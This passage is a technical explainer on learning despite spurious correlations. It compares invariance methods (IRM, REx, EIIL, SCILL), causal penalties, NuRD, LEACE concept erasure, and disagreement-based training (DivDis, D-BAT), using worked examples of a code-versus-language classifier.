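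Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. The gradient measures whether making the model more or less confident would lower the loss in environment $e$. It is zero in every environment if the model's confidence is right everywhere, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for nonzero gradients.

Risk extrapolation (REx) compares the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose two versions. V-REx adds the variance of the environments' losses to their sum:

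$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary training, and with a very large $\beta$ training aims almost entirely to make the losses equal. The other version, MM-REx, minimises the worst weighted combination of the losses. The weights sum to 1, and each must be at least $\lambda_{\min}$, which is negative. Negative weights correspond to hypothetical environments that differ from each other more than the real ones do.

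### An example with two archives

Suppose the developer's archives are the same size and each label is equally common in both. The code feature matches the label on 75% of passages in each archive, while language matches it on 90% in archive A and 60% in archive B. Their errors are independent given the label. In the pooled data, both features match the label on 75% of passages, so they predict it equally well.

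A predictor that uses only code should give odds of 3 to 1 for the label that code indicates. In the pooled data, the same is true of a predictor that uses only language. ERM does better by using both features, giving odds of 9 to 1 when they agree and even odds when they disagree. The methods compare the following quantities, with losses in nats.

| | Code only | Language only | ERM (both features) |
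|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in archive A | 0.562 | 0.398 | 0.337 |
| Average loss in archive B | 0.562 | 0.727 | 0.590 |
| Average loss over both archives | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.463 |
| IRMv1 gradient in A and in B | 0 and 0 | −0.165 and +0.165 | −0.099 and +0.099 |
| IRMv1 penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.054 | 0.020 |
| V-REx variance | 0 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| MM-REx loss with $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ | 0.562 | 1.057 | 0.843 |

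For a predictor that uses one feature, the IRMv1 gradient is $s(\sigma(s)-p)$, where $s$ is the log-odds the predictor gives to its answer, $\sigma(s)$ is the corresponding probability, and $p$ is how often the answer is right. The predictor that uses language has $s=\log 3\approx1.10$ and $\sigma(s)=0.75$, so its gradient in archive A is $1.10\times(0.75-0.90)=-0.165$. The negative sign means that greater confidence would reduce the loss in A. In B, less confidence would reduce the loss. The exact IRM constraint concerns the best log-odds in each archive, which are 2.20 in A and 0.41 in B for language, and 1.10 in both for code.

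ICP would give the same result, because predictions from code are wrong on 25% of passages in each archive, while predictions from language are wrong on 10% in archive A and 40% in archive B. MM-REx gives archive B's loss a weight of 2 and archive A's a weight of −1. For predictions from language, the weighted sum equals the loss in an imaginary archive where language matches the label on only $2\times60-90=30\%$ of passages.

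The code predictor has a lower penalised loss than the ERM predictor only if the penalty weight is fairly large, above about 10 for $\lambda$ in IRMv1 or about 12 for $\beta$ in V-REx. Any finite weight still leaves some reliance on language, because a small reliance reduces the loss in proportion to its size but adds a penalty in proportion to its square. In the limit of large $\beta$, only predictors that ignore language remain, at least among those that treat the two labels alike.

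Group DRO, with the archives as its groups, still uses language. It minimises the loss in archive B, the harder one, where language is right 60% of the time. The best predictor for B combines both features and has a loss of 0.547 there, compared with 0.562 for the code predictor. Code has more influence than language in this predictor, so the prediction follows code whenever the two disagree. But if language had matched the label more often than code in both archives, Group DRO would have followed language. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that objectives of this kind amount to a weighted average of the environments' losses, which doesn't penalise a feature for being unstable.

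All of this assumes that the unstable feature is the spurious one. If the archives differed in how carefully annotators judged whether a passage was code, the code feature might match the label on 90% of passages in one archive and 60% in the other, while language stayed at 75%. The same calculation would then select language. Smaller differences in labelling errors also cause problems. Krueger and colleagues found that REx performs poorly when some environments are noisier than others, because it doesn't distinguish unavoidable errors from those a better model would avoid. IRM can handle this in regression, where noise doesn't necessarily change the best prediction. In a classification task like the developer's, extra labelling errors change the probability of each label, so IRM's penalty also rises.

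### When both features match every label

Now suppose that code and language both match the label on every passage in both archives. The two rules then have the same losses, gradients and variances, and all the losses and penalties approach zero as the predictors become more confident. Both rules are invariant, so the environments provide no reason to prefer one over the other.

More archives wouldn't help if all their code were in Spanish and all their prose in English, because language would have the same relation to the label in each one. This is true even if one archive is mostly code and another mostly prose. Splitting one archive at random doesn't help either, because both halves follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting it by an arbitrary variable may introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the relation the developer wants to keep.

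Environments can distinguish the intended feature from the spurious one only if the spurious feature's relation to the label changes between them and the intended feature's relation does not. If code matches every label, language's relation to the label can change only in an archive that contains conflict examples. The language rule already gets those examples wrong in the pooled data, so knowing which archive each example came from is most useful in a noisy tie, where neither feature matches every label.

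### How many environments are enough

Two archives were enough in the example because it had only one spurious feature. With several, a combination can be stable across archives even if no single feature is. Suppose the passages have a numerical score for language and another for line length. Each score averages $+m$ for one label and $-m$ for the other, with independent noise of variance 1. In archive A, $m$ is 3 for language and 1 for line length, and in archive B it is 1 for language and 3 for line length. The sum of the two scores averages $+4$ or $-4$ in both archives. A classifier that uses only this sum therefore has the same best weight in A and B, and with that weight it satisfies the IRM constraint. It would violate the constraint if a third archive had $m$ equal to 1 for both scores, because the sum would average $+2$ or $-2$ there and its best weight would be different.

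Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version. They assume Gaussian features, unlimited data from each environment and a linear model. Let $E$ be the number of environments and $d_e$ the number of dimensions in which features with a changing relation to the label can vary. Apart from degenerate cases, the solution of the IRM objective ignores these features if and only if

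$$E>d_e.$$

With fewer environments, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best predictor without them, so the optimal solution to the objective is the wrong model. A predictor that uses only spurious features can even make fewer errors than the intended one in training environments where those features are strong enough.

REx has a similar requirement. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses across environments identify the causes of the label in a linear model if the environments include three different interventions on each input variable. Ten variables would therefore require 30 interventions. The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues prove also requires more environments as the number of dimensions grows, although two were often enough in their experiments. Two may be enough for a benchmark with one artificial spurious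 feature, but the background of a photograph can vary in far more ways than a developer can cover by collecting environments.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features on nearly all the training data and behaves like an ERM-trained model everywhere else. The share of training inputs on which it uses the spurious features shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions, $d_e$. With 1,000 dimensions and one moderate setting of the proof's free parameter, that share is below one in ten trillion, too small to detect in a realistic sample. IRMv1's penalty for this predictor is tiny. In a new environment sufficiently far from the training environments, the predictor follows the spurious features on almost every input, and if their relation to the label has reversed, it can be wrong more than 95% of the time. The proof shows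 that a low penalty doesn't rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

### When the intended feature determines the label

In the example with two archives, language contains information about the label that code lacks, since code is right only 75% of the time. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call an intended feature like code partially informative. An intended feature is fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label. They argue that the intended feature is fully informative in most datasets with human labels, because annotators look at the object and ignore the background.

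IRM has less to work with when the intended feature is fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues report that it did far better than ERM on the usual Colored MNIST, whose labels contain deliberate errors, but no better on a version where the digit determines the label. They explain this with a small example. The intended feature $x_1$ is 0 or 1 and equals the label. The spurious feature $x_2$ is also 0 or 1 and equals the label with a probability that varies between environments but is always above one half. Consider a classifier that answers 1 when

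$$2x_1+x_2\ge1.5.$$

This classifier is right on all four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it makes no errors in any environment and a penalty based on the error rate can't exclude it. But it still depends on $x_2$, so if a later input has $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, the sum is 1 and the answer is wrong. Even unlimited training environments wouldn't exclude the classifier, because they would all contain the same four combinations.

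Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which requires the representation to keep as little information about the input as possible. If $x_2$ matches the label 90% of the time, the sum $2x_1+x_2$ takes four values and carries about 1.47 bits, while $x_1$ alone carries 1 bit. Both allow perfect predictions, so the bottleneck favours $x_1$. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining invariance with the bottleneck works for fully and partially informative features, under assumptions that include a linear labelling rule that stays the same and intended features that stay within the range covered in training. If the intended features go outside that range, no algorithm can guarantee correct predictions, because several labelling rules could have produced the training data.

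The bottleneck also fails when the correlation is complete. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the representations $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1+x_2$ each take two values, carry 1 bit and allow perfect predictions in every environment.

### Inferring the environments

Many datasets have no record of environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose to construct them from the errors of a biased model. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

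1. Train a reference model, for example with ERM, and keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM or Group DRO.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the most revealing split puts the examples where this feature matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In the pooled archives, language would match the label on 100% of passages in one inferred environment and 0% in the other, while code would match it on 75% in both, so the final model would learn code. On Waterbirds, where the ERM model used a mixture of bird and background, EIIL still improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over ERM.

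Like JTT and LfF, EIIL depends on the reference model having the right bias. An ERM model trained on the pooled archives doesn't have it, because it uses both features equally. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work proving that some knowledge of the spurious correlation is necessary when the environments are unlabeled.

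Chen and colleagues also identify two ways inferred groups can fail even with a suitable reference model. First, there may be several spurious features. Suppose colour matches a digit's label 90% of the time and a patch in the image matches it 80% of the time, independently given the label. The reference model follows colour when the two disagree, so the inferred groups separate images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour doesn't. The patch still matches the label on 80% of images in each group, so it looks invariant. Second, the groups can contain different proportions of each label. When EIIL inferred two groups from MNLI, the training set for their language-inference experiments, the ratio between two of the labels was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

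Chen and colleagues' method, SCILL, divides the training data into groups within which the reference model's output no longer predicts the label. It then weights each example by $P(y)/P(y\mid g)$, where $y$ is its label and $g$ its group, so that every group has the same balance of labels. They prove that this removes the spurious features if the reference model uses only those features and predicts the label as well as they allow, and if the intended and spurious features are independent given the label.

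When the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label, these methods have nothing to infer, just as JTT has an empty error set. A different reference model wouldn't help, because code and language both match the label on every example, however the data is grouped. SCILL could make the reference model's output uninformative only by giving each label its own group, and a group with a single label contains no evidence about what distinguishes that label from the other.

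### Comparisons with ordinary training

Invariance methods did very well on Colored MNIST in early tests. Colour matches the label on 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments and on 10% in the test environment, and a model that used only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues report test accuracies of 17.1% for ERM, 22.3% for Group DRO over the environments, 66.9% for IRM and 68.7% for V-REx. They note that some of the results come from settings tuned on the test set.

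This tuning matters because a developer who selected models by accuracy on ordinary validation data would reject the invariant one. In the training environments, ERM's accuracy was 87.4% and IRM's was 70.8%. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks, to compare methods under consistent selection rules, and found that none reliably beat ERM. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on four DomainBed datasets, choosing settings with data from the training environments. On each dataset, V-REx's average accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of both ERM's and IRM's. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, all three methods reached about 52%.

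The methods are also sensitive to their settings. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of labels, digits or shades also differed between environments, then tried 340 random combinations of settings. When these differences were large, no combination brought IRM above chance, while V-REx exceeded chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three versions. That improvement is of little use to someone who can't tell which settings worked.

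Chen and colleagues measured the effect of selection directly. The table gives test accuracy (%) for EIIL and SCILL with the IRM penalty. The digits have two spurious features, a colour and a patch, and a model that used only shape could reach about 75%. For language inference, the researchers trained on MNLI and tested on HANS.

| | ERM | EIIL | SCILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, settings chosen on ordinary validation data | 50.6 | 50.6 | 62.5 |
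| Digits, settings chosen on data like the test data | 54.5 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| HANS, settings chosen on ordinary validation data | 64.9 | 65.4 | 69.1 |
| HANS, settings chosen on data like the test data | 64.9 | 66.4 | 68.7 |

EIIL's advantage on the digits disappeared when the researchers used ordinary validation data. SCILL kept most of its advantage, but it needed information beyond the labels. For language inference, its reference model used syntactic features that people had designed to capture the spurious correlation. When Chen and colleagues chose settings by performance on the inferred groups instead of overall accuracy, SCILL's accuracy on the digits rose to 67.5% without any test data. A developer with marked environments can similarly hold out a whole environment for validation, if the spurious feature relates to the label differently there.

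## Using a known spurious attribute and a causal model

To use environment methods, a developer needs to know where each passage came from, but not which feature is spurious. Suppose she has identified language as the spurious feature and recorded it for every passage. Researchers often call such a recorded feature an attribute. Several methods use the record to make a model's predictions or internal representation independent of the attribute, but which kind of independence is right depends on how the data arose.

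### Two causal diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) compare two diagrams, which differ in the direction of the arrow between input and label:

- The label causes the input: rating → text ← genre. A reviewer's opinion of a film (the label) and the film's genre (the attribute) both influence what she writes.
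- The input causes the label: sentiment → text → votes. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful (the label) after reading it, and the review's sentiment (the attribute) influences its wording.

In both diagrams, the attribute can also correlate with the label without causing it. They may share a cause, such as the type of product. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews may vote more generously. Data selection can also create the correlation. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they are excellent, genre will predict the rating.

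The goal in either case is counterfactual invariance, which means that the prediction would stay the same if only the attribute changed. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been with attribute value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

A developer can't check this directly on ordinary data, because each passage exists in only one language. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy on such data. Here $Y$ is the label and $Z$ is the attribute.

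| How the data arose | Condition on the predictions | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ given $Y$ | Inputs with the same label but different attribute values |
| The input causes the label, which may share a cause with the attribute | $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ | All inputs with one attribute value and all inputs with the other |
| The input causes the label, and selection links the label to the attribute | $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ given $Y$ | Inputs with the same label but different attribute values |

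The last row also requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that the attribute and the parts of the input it doesn't affect together contain all the input's information about the label.

If the developer took her code from software projects and her prose from newspapers, the kind of passage determined the text, so the first row applies. If annotators read and labelled the passages, the input caused the label, but the correlation with language still comes from which passages she collected. The last row then applies, and its condition is the same as the first row's.

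### Penalties that impose independence

To impose these conditions, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The marginal penalty is

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0),\,P(f(X)\mid Z=1)\big),$$

and the conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each label:

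$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0,Y=y),\,P(f(X)\mid Z=1,Y=y)\big).$$

They tested both penalties on Amazon clothing reviews, using BERT to predict the score. They first altered the words "the" and "a" in the reviews so that their spelling carried a spurious signal. The conditional penalty is the right one for this data because the score influences the text. With it, changing the spelling flipped as few as 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Making the marginal penalty strong enough to stabilise the predicted probabilities greatly reduced accuracy. In another test, where the label was a product category and the attribute was sentiment, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

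A low penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, because the penalties compare distributions. When the language changes, a model could raise its score for half the passages and lower it for the other half, and the distribution might stay the same.

### What happens when the correlation is complete

In the developer's collection, every Spanish passage is code and every English passage is prose. Her record of languages therefore contains the same information as her labels, and neither penalty can use it to separate the two features.

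The conditional penalty compares Spanish code with English code, and Spanish prose with English prose. Each comparison lacks one of its groups, so the penalty is undefined. If the software skips empty groups, the penalty is zero for every model and training reduces to ERM.

The marginal penalty is still defined, but it compares all the code with all the prose. Reducing it to zero makes the predictions independent of the label as well as the language, so the model performs at chance. A weaker penalty doesn't help either, because the code rule and the language rule make the same predictions on the training data and so receive the same penalty.

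The damage begins before the correlation is complete. Suppose both labels and both languages are equally common, and language matches the label on a share $r$ of passages, with $r$ at least one half. A classifier that answers "code" equally often for both languages can be right on at most

$$1.5-r$$

of them. This is 100% when $r$ is 0.5, 60% when it is 0.9 and 50% when it is 1.

Researchers in causal inference call this problem a failure of overlap. If doctors give a drug to every severely ill patient and to nobody else, no one can use their records to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the illness, because no two patients differ in only one of them. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance, but their proof assumes a form of overlap in which each attribute value in the data occurs with at least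 two different labels. A complete correlation violates this assumption because each attribute value occurs with only one label.

### Nuisance-randomised distillation

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for attributes with too many values to form groups. The attribute, which the paper calls a nuisance, can be a whole region of an image, such as the border around a bird, so nobody has to label each background as land or water.

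Nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD) has two steps. It first makes the nuisance independent of the label, either by generating new inputs for random combinations of the two or by giving each training example the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)}.$$

If the labels are equally common and language matches the label in 90% of examples, each example where they conflict gets a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$ and every other example gets $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. The two groups then have equal total weight.

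The other step, distillation, is needed because some features mix the label and the nuisance. Suppose $x_1$ equals $y-z$ plus a lot of noise and $x_2$ equals $y+z$ plus very little noise. Adding them cancels the nuisance $z$, but a classifier trained on the reweighted data will rely more on $x_2$ because it is less noisy, so its predictions will still depend on $z$. NuRD therefore learns a representation $r(x)$ that predicts the label well, with a penalty on the information that $r(x)$ and the label together carry about the nuisance.

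Puli and colleagues trained on data in which the nuisance matched the label 90% of the time and tested on data with the relation reversed. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The reference for the digits is the best possible accuracy without colour, and for the birds it is the accuracy of a model trained on balanced data.

| | ERM | NuRD with weights | NuRD with generated images | Reference |
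|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10 | 75 | 68 | 75 |
| Waterbirds, with the image border as nuisance | 66 | 83 | about chance | 90 |
| Pneumonia X-rays, with the image border as nuisance | 37 | 61 | 41 | none |

The pneumonia images came from two collections, one supplying most of the sick patients and the other most of the healthy ones. Puli and colleagues consider even 61% too low for clinical use.

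NuRD's theory also assumes overlap, meaning that $p(z\mid y)$ is positive for every combination of nuisance and label. As the correlation approaches 100%, the weight on a conflict example grows without limit, and at 100% there are no conflict examples to weight. All the developer's passages then get the same weight, 0.5, which leaves her data unchanged. Puli and colleagues describe the same outcome as a training fault that occurs when the model estimating $p(y\mid z)$ memorises the labels. It then outputs 1 for every example, and the weights no longer break the correlation. They prevent this by estimating each example's weight with a model trained on other examples. That doesn't help when the correlation is complete, because 1 is then the correct estimate. A generator trained only on the developer's passages has no English code to learn from either.

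### Removing a concept from the representation

A developer can also leave the network as it is and remove the attribute from its activations before training a classifier on them. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a formula for doing this with the smallest possible change. They prove that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute, or equivalently when

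$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=0.$$

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions that correlate with $Z$, and reverses the rescaling. If $Z$ and $Y$ are the same variable, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$ becomes zero too, and no linear classifier can learn the task from the training data.

In the probe example from the section on feature strength, changing prose to code moved the average activation by $(2,0)$, and changing English to Spanish moved it by $(1,3)$. Spanish code and English prose therefore differ by $(3,3)$, and LEACE removes this direction. The only linear score left is proportional to $(1,-1)\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation measured from the centre of the grid. This score averages 0 for both kinds of training passage.

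A partial correlation causes a partial loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a chest drain and 11% of those without, a difference of $\beta=0.77$. After LEACE has removed the drain, a linear score for collapsed lungs must have the same average with and without a drain. Since most patients with drains are sick, the score has to be lower for a patient with a drain than for one with the same diagnosis and no drain. If the score separates sick from healthy patients by $d$ within each group, the gap between sick patients with a drain and healthy patients without one shrinks to

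$$(1-\beta)\,d,$$

or 23% of $d$ in this hospital. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 within each group corresponds to only about 0.65 for these pairs. At $\beta=1$ it would be 0.5.

He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which removes only the differences between patients with and without drains who have the same diagnosis. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the linear accuracy that LEACE had lost. But it needs both kinds of patient in each diagnosis. If drains and diagnosis are completely correlated, there are no such differences to remove, so the formula returns the activations unchanged.

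*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) instead requires an eraser to set the covariance with the attribute to zero while preserving the covariance with the label. When the two covariances are identical, no eraser can do both. The paper also proves that two erasers which remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if the developer retrains a linear classifier without regularisation, so she can't avoid the problem by switching to another eraser that removes those directions.

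### A second dataset or an intervention

The missing comparison can come from a second dataset in which the attribute varies independently of the intended feature. This dataset doesn't need task labels. Suppose the developer finds an archive of Spanish and English documents. Half of the documents in each language are code, but nobody has recorded which ones. She can train on her original labels and apply the marginal penalty to the archive, where the four rules that fit her labels make different predictions.

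| Rule | Spanish documents classified as code | English documents classified as code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Language | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Both features required | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Either feature sufficient | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

Only the code rule avoids the penalty. Code and language don't have to be exactly independent. If 60% of the Spanish documents and 40% of the English ones were code, the code rule would have a difference of 20 points, and each of the other rules would have a difference of at least 60.

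The archive can also be used to find the direction an eraser should remove. Because code is equally common in both languages in the archive, the average Spanish and English activations differ by $(1,3)$, the effect of language alone. Removing this direction leaves a score proportional to $(3,-1)\cdot h$, which averages $+3$ for code and $-3$ for prose in either language. A classifier trained on the original labels would then get all four cells right.

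This works only if language affects the activations in the same way in both datasets. The eraser's guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit it. He and colleagues find that, when the attribute is easy to detect, the squared size of the difference remaining in new data is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. Any remaining difference still matches every label in the original collection, so a classifier can learn to use it. Nonlinear classifiers may recover the attribute even after perfect linear erasure.

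The developer could also change the attribute itself. She could ask bilingual programmers and journalists to write new passages in a language she picks at random, so that language no longer correlates with the label in the new data. Or she could have existing passages translated, as in the earlier discussion of edited inputs, and penalise any difference between the predictions for a passage and its translation. Her labels already require the answer "code" for Spanish code, so the English version must get the same answer. The same argument applies to prose, so only the code rule both fits the labels and gives the same answer for each passage and its translation. This method needs no new task labels.

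An intervention must not change the intended feature. Comparing X-rays of the same patient before and after doctors insert a chest drain wouldn't isolate the drain, because the drain is meant to let the lung expand again.

### When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

Removing a spurious feature can make a model less accurate, even when the core features are left intact. Khani and Liang (2020) show this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear models with more features than training examples. In their setting, the core features completely determine the target, so the spurious feature adds no information.

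In one example, the target is $y=2z_1+2z_2$, and the only training example has $z_1=1$, $z_2=0$ and $y=2$. Without the spurious feature, the smallest weights that fit this example give the prediction $2z_1$, which ignores $z_2$. With a spurious feature $s=z_1+2z_2$, which equals 1 on the training example, the prediction $z_1+s$ fits with smaller weights. This prediction equals $2z_1+2z_2$, which is correct for every input, so removing $s$ makes the model worse. If $s$ had been $z_1-2z_2$, the same training would have produced $2z_1-2z_2$, and removing $s$ would have helped.

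The spurious feature changes what the model assumes about directions in which the training data don't vary, and that assumption may be better or worse than assuming no effect. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the spurious feature against the target doesn't determine which. They also prove that keeping the feature never increases the error when the target is a fixed multiple of it in both training and test data. But such a test set contains no conflict examples, so the result doesn't show that the feature is safe to use elsewhere.

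A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a test of the same effect on CelebA. A small network used a photograph and a separate yes-or-no entry for earrings to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. Removing the entry reduced overall accuracy by about one percentage point from 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both earrings and lipstick or neither, but rose substantially for those who wore only one. Before the entry was removed, accuracy was 33% for people with earrings and no lipstick. The photographs could still show the earrings, so the test did not remove all information about them.

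When a dataset has several spurious features, removing one can increase the model's reliance on the others. In CelebA, removing hair colour made a model more sensitive to earrings. A developer who erases language may get a classifier that uses line length instead, if line length also matches her labels.

Khani and Liang recover the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. They use the model that has the spurious feature to label new examples, then train a second model on those labels without access to the feature. This carries over the first model's assumptions, so it is risky when the correlation is complete. If the first model classifies by language, it will label Spanish prose as code, and the second model can learn to recognise Spanish from the words themselves.

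## Training several models that disagree, then choosing one

A second model that learns from a first model's predictions can learn its mistakes too. The developer can instead train both models on the original labels and encourage them to learn different rules. If one model classifies passages by whether they are code and the other by which language they are in, they will disagree about English code and Spanish prose, and she can use a label for one such passage to choose between them.

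The two rules never disagree on her own collection, so she also needs target data, meaning inputs from the setting where she will use the model. These don't need labels at first. Lee and colleagues based their method, DivDis ("Diversify and Disambiguate"), on this idea.

### How DivDis finds different rules

DivDis trains one neural network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share all the earlier layers, but each makes its own prediction. Training repeats the following steps:

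1. Take a batch of labelled passages and a batch of unlabelled target passages.
2. Compute each head's cross-entropy loss on the labelled passages.
3. For each pair of heads, compute the mutual information between their predictions on the target passages.
4. Compare how often each head gives each answer on the target passages with an expected distribution $p(y)$.
5. Adjust the network to reduce a weighted sum of these quantities.

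With $\hat y_i$ as the prediction of head $f_i$, the sum is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term keeps every head accurate on the labelled data. The mutual information $I$ in the second term is zero if one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over a count of disagreements because a head could disagree with another on every target example by reversing its answers while still using the same feature, whereas mutual information is as high for two opposite heads as for two identical ones.

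Suppose the target data are the archive from the previous section, in which all four combinations of code and language are equally common. The heads could then learn any of the following pairs of rules, all of which fit the developer's labels.

| Rules of the two heads | Documents on which they agree | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and code | 100% | 0.693 |
| Code and "both features required" | 75% | 0.216 |
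| "Both required" and "either sufficient" | 50% | 0.085 |
| Code and language | 50% | 0 |

The pair that separates the two features has the lowest value. The two mixed rules, "both required" and "either sufficient", disagree on just as many documents, but they aren't independent, because any document that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

A head that gave the same answer to every target passage would also have zero mutual information with any other head. The last term in the sum discourages this by penalising heads whose answers are distributed very differently from $p(y)$, which can be the share of each label in the training data. It also penalises the mixed rules, because they label 25% and 75% of the archive as code instead of 50%. The developer doesn't have to know the true shares exactly. On ordinary Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues set the expected share as low as 0.1 and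 still reached a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

In a two-dimensional example, both heads at first learned much the same rule as ERM. Their rules diverged after about 100 training steps, once the heads fitted the labels and the mutual information began to fall. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ERM step, because the network processes a second batch.

### How many labels the choice takes

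If one head follows code, the other follows language, and the labels contain no errors, a single labelled conflict example decides between them. The difficulty is finding one. If a share $q$ of the target passages are conflict examples and the developer labels $m$ of them at random, the chance of including at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

With $q=5\%$, she needs 59 labels for a 95% chance. She needs 5 labels if half the passages are conflict examples and 299 if only 1% are.

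She can use the trained heads to find these passages. DivDis ranks the target passages by the total difference between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$, and selects those at the top for labeling. On MNIST-CIFAR, which pairs digits with vehicles, one label chosen this way was enough to pick the better head, while random selection needed about 32. The advantage of random selection is that she can collect the labels before training.

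Lee and colleagues also prove a general bound. With $N$ heads and a gap of $\Delta$ between the error rates of the best two, the best head wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels. For two heads, a gap of 5 points and $\delta=0.05$, this is 3,506 labels, compared with 59 in the calculation above. The bound is so much larger because it allows for errors by both heads, whereas the calculation assumes that one of them is always right.

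In a noisy tie, one label isn't enough to choose between the heads. Suppose the code feature matches the label on 75% of target passages, and language, which no longer predicts anything there, matches it on 50%. If the errors are independent, the code head matches the label on three-quarters of the passages where the heads disagree. With nine labels from these passages, there is a 95% chance that the majority favors the code head. If language also matches the label on 75% of target passages, each head matches about half of these labels, and more labels of the same quality don't help. She would then need someone to judge more carefully whether each passage is code.

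She should also take labels from both conflict cells, because a head that has learned a mixed rule classifies one cell correctly and the other incorrectly.

Sometimes the original training data are enough to choose a head. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction, to a training image of a digit and a vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer, but Grad-CAM showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the label records the vehicle can then pick the right head without labelling any target data.

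### Forcing disagreement one model at a time

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a related method called D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). It uses separate networks instead of heads and trains them in sequence. The first network, $h_1$, is an ordinary ERM model. The second, $h_2$, minimises its loss on the labelled data plus $\alpha$ times an agreement penalty on the unlabelled data. For a yes-or-no label, the penalty on an input is

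$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to label $y$. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If the first network is 99% sure that a Spanish newspaper article is code, the penalty is 3.92 when the second is equally sure, 0.69 when it is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99% sure of the opposite.

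Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both networks at once, but this tended to produce two fairly complex rules and lose the simplest one. They prefer to keep the simplest rule as a candidate, since nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious.

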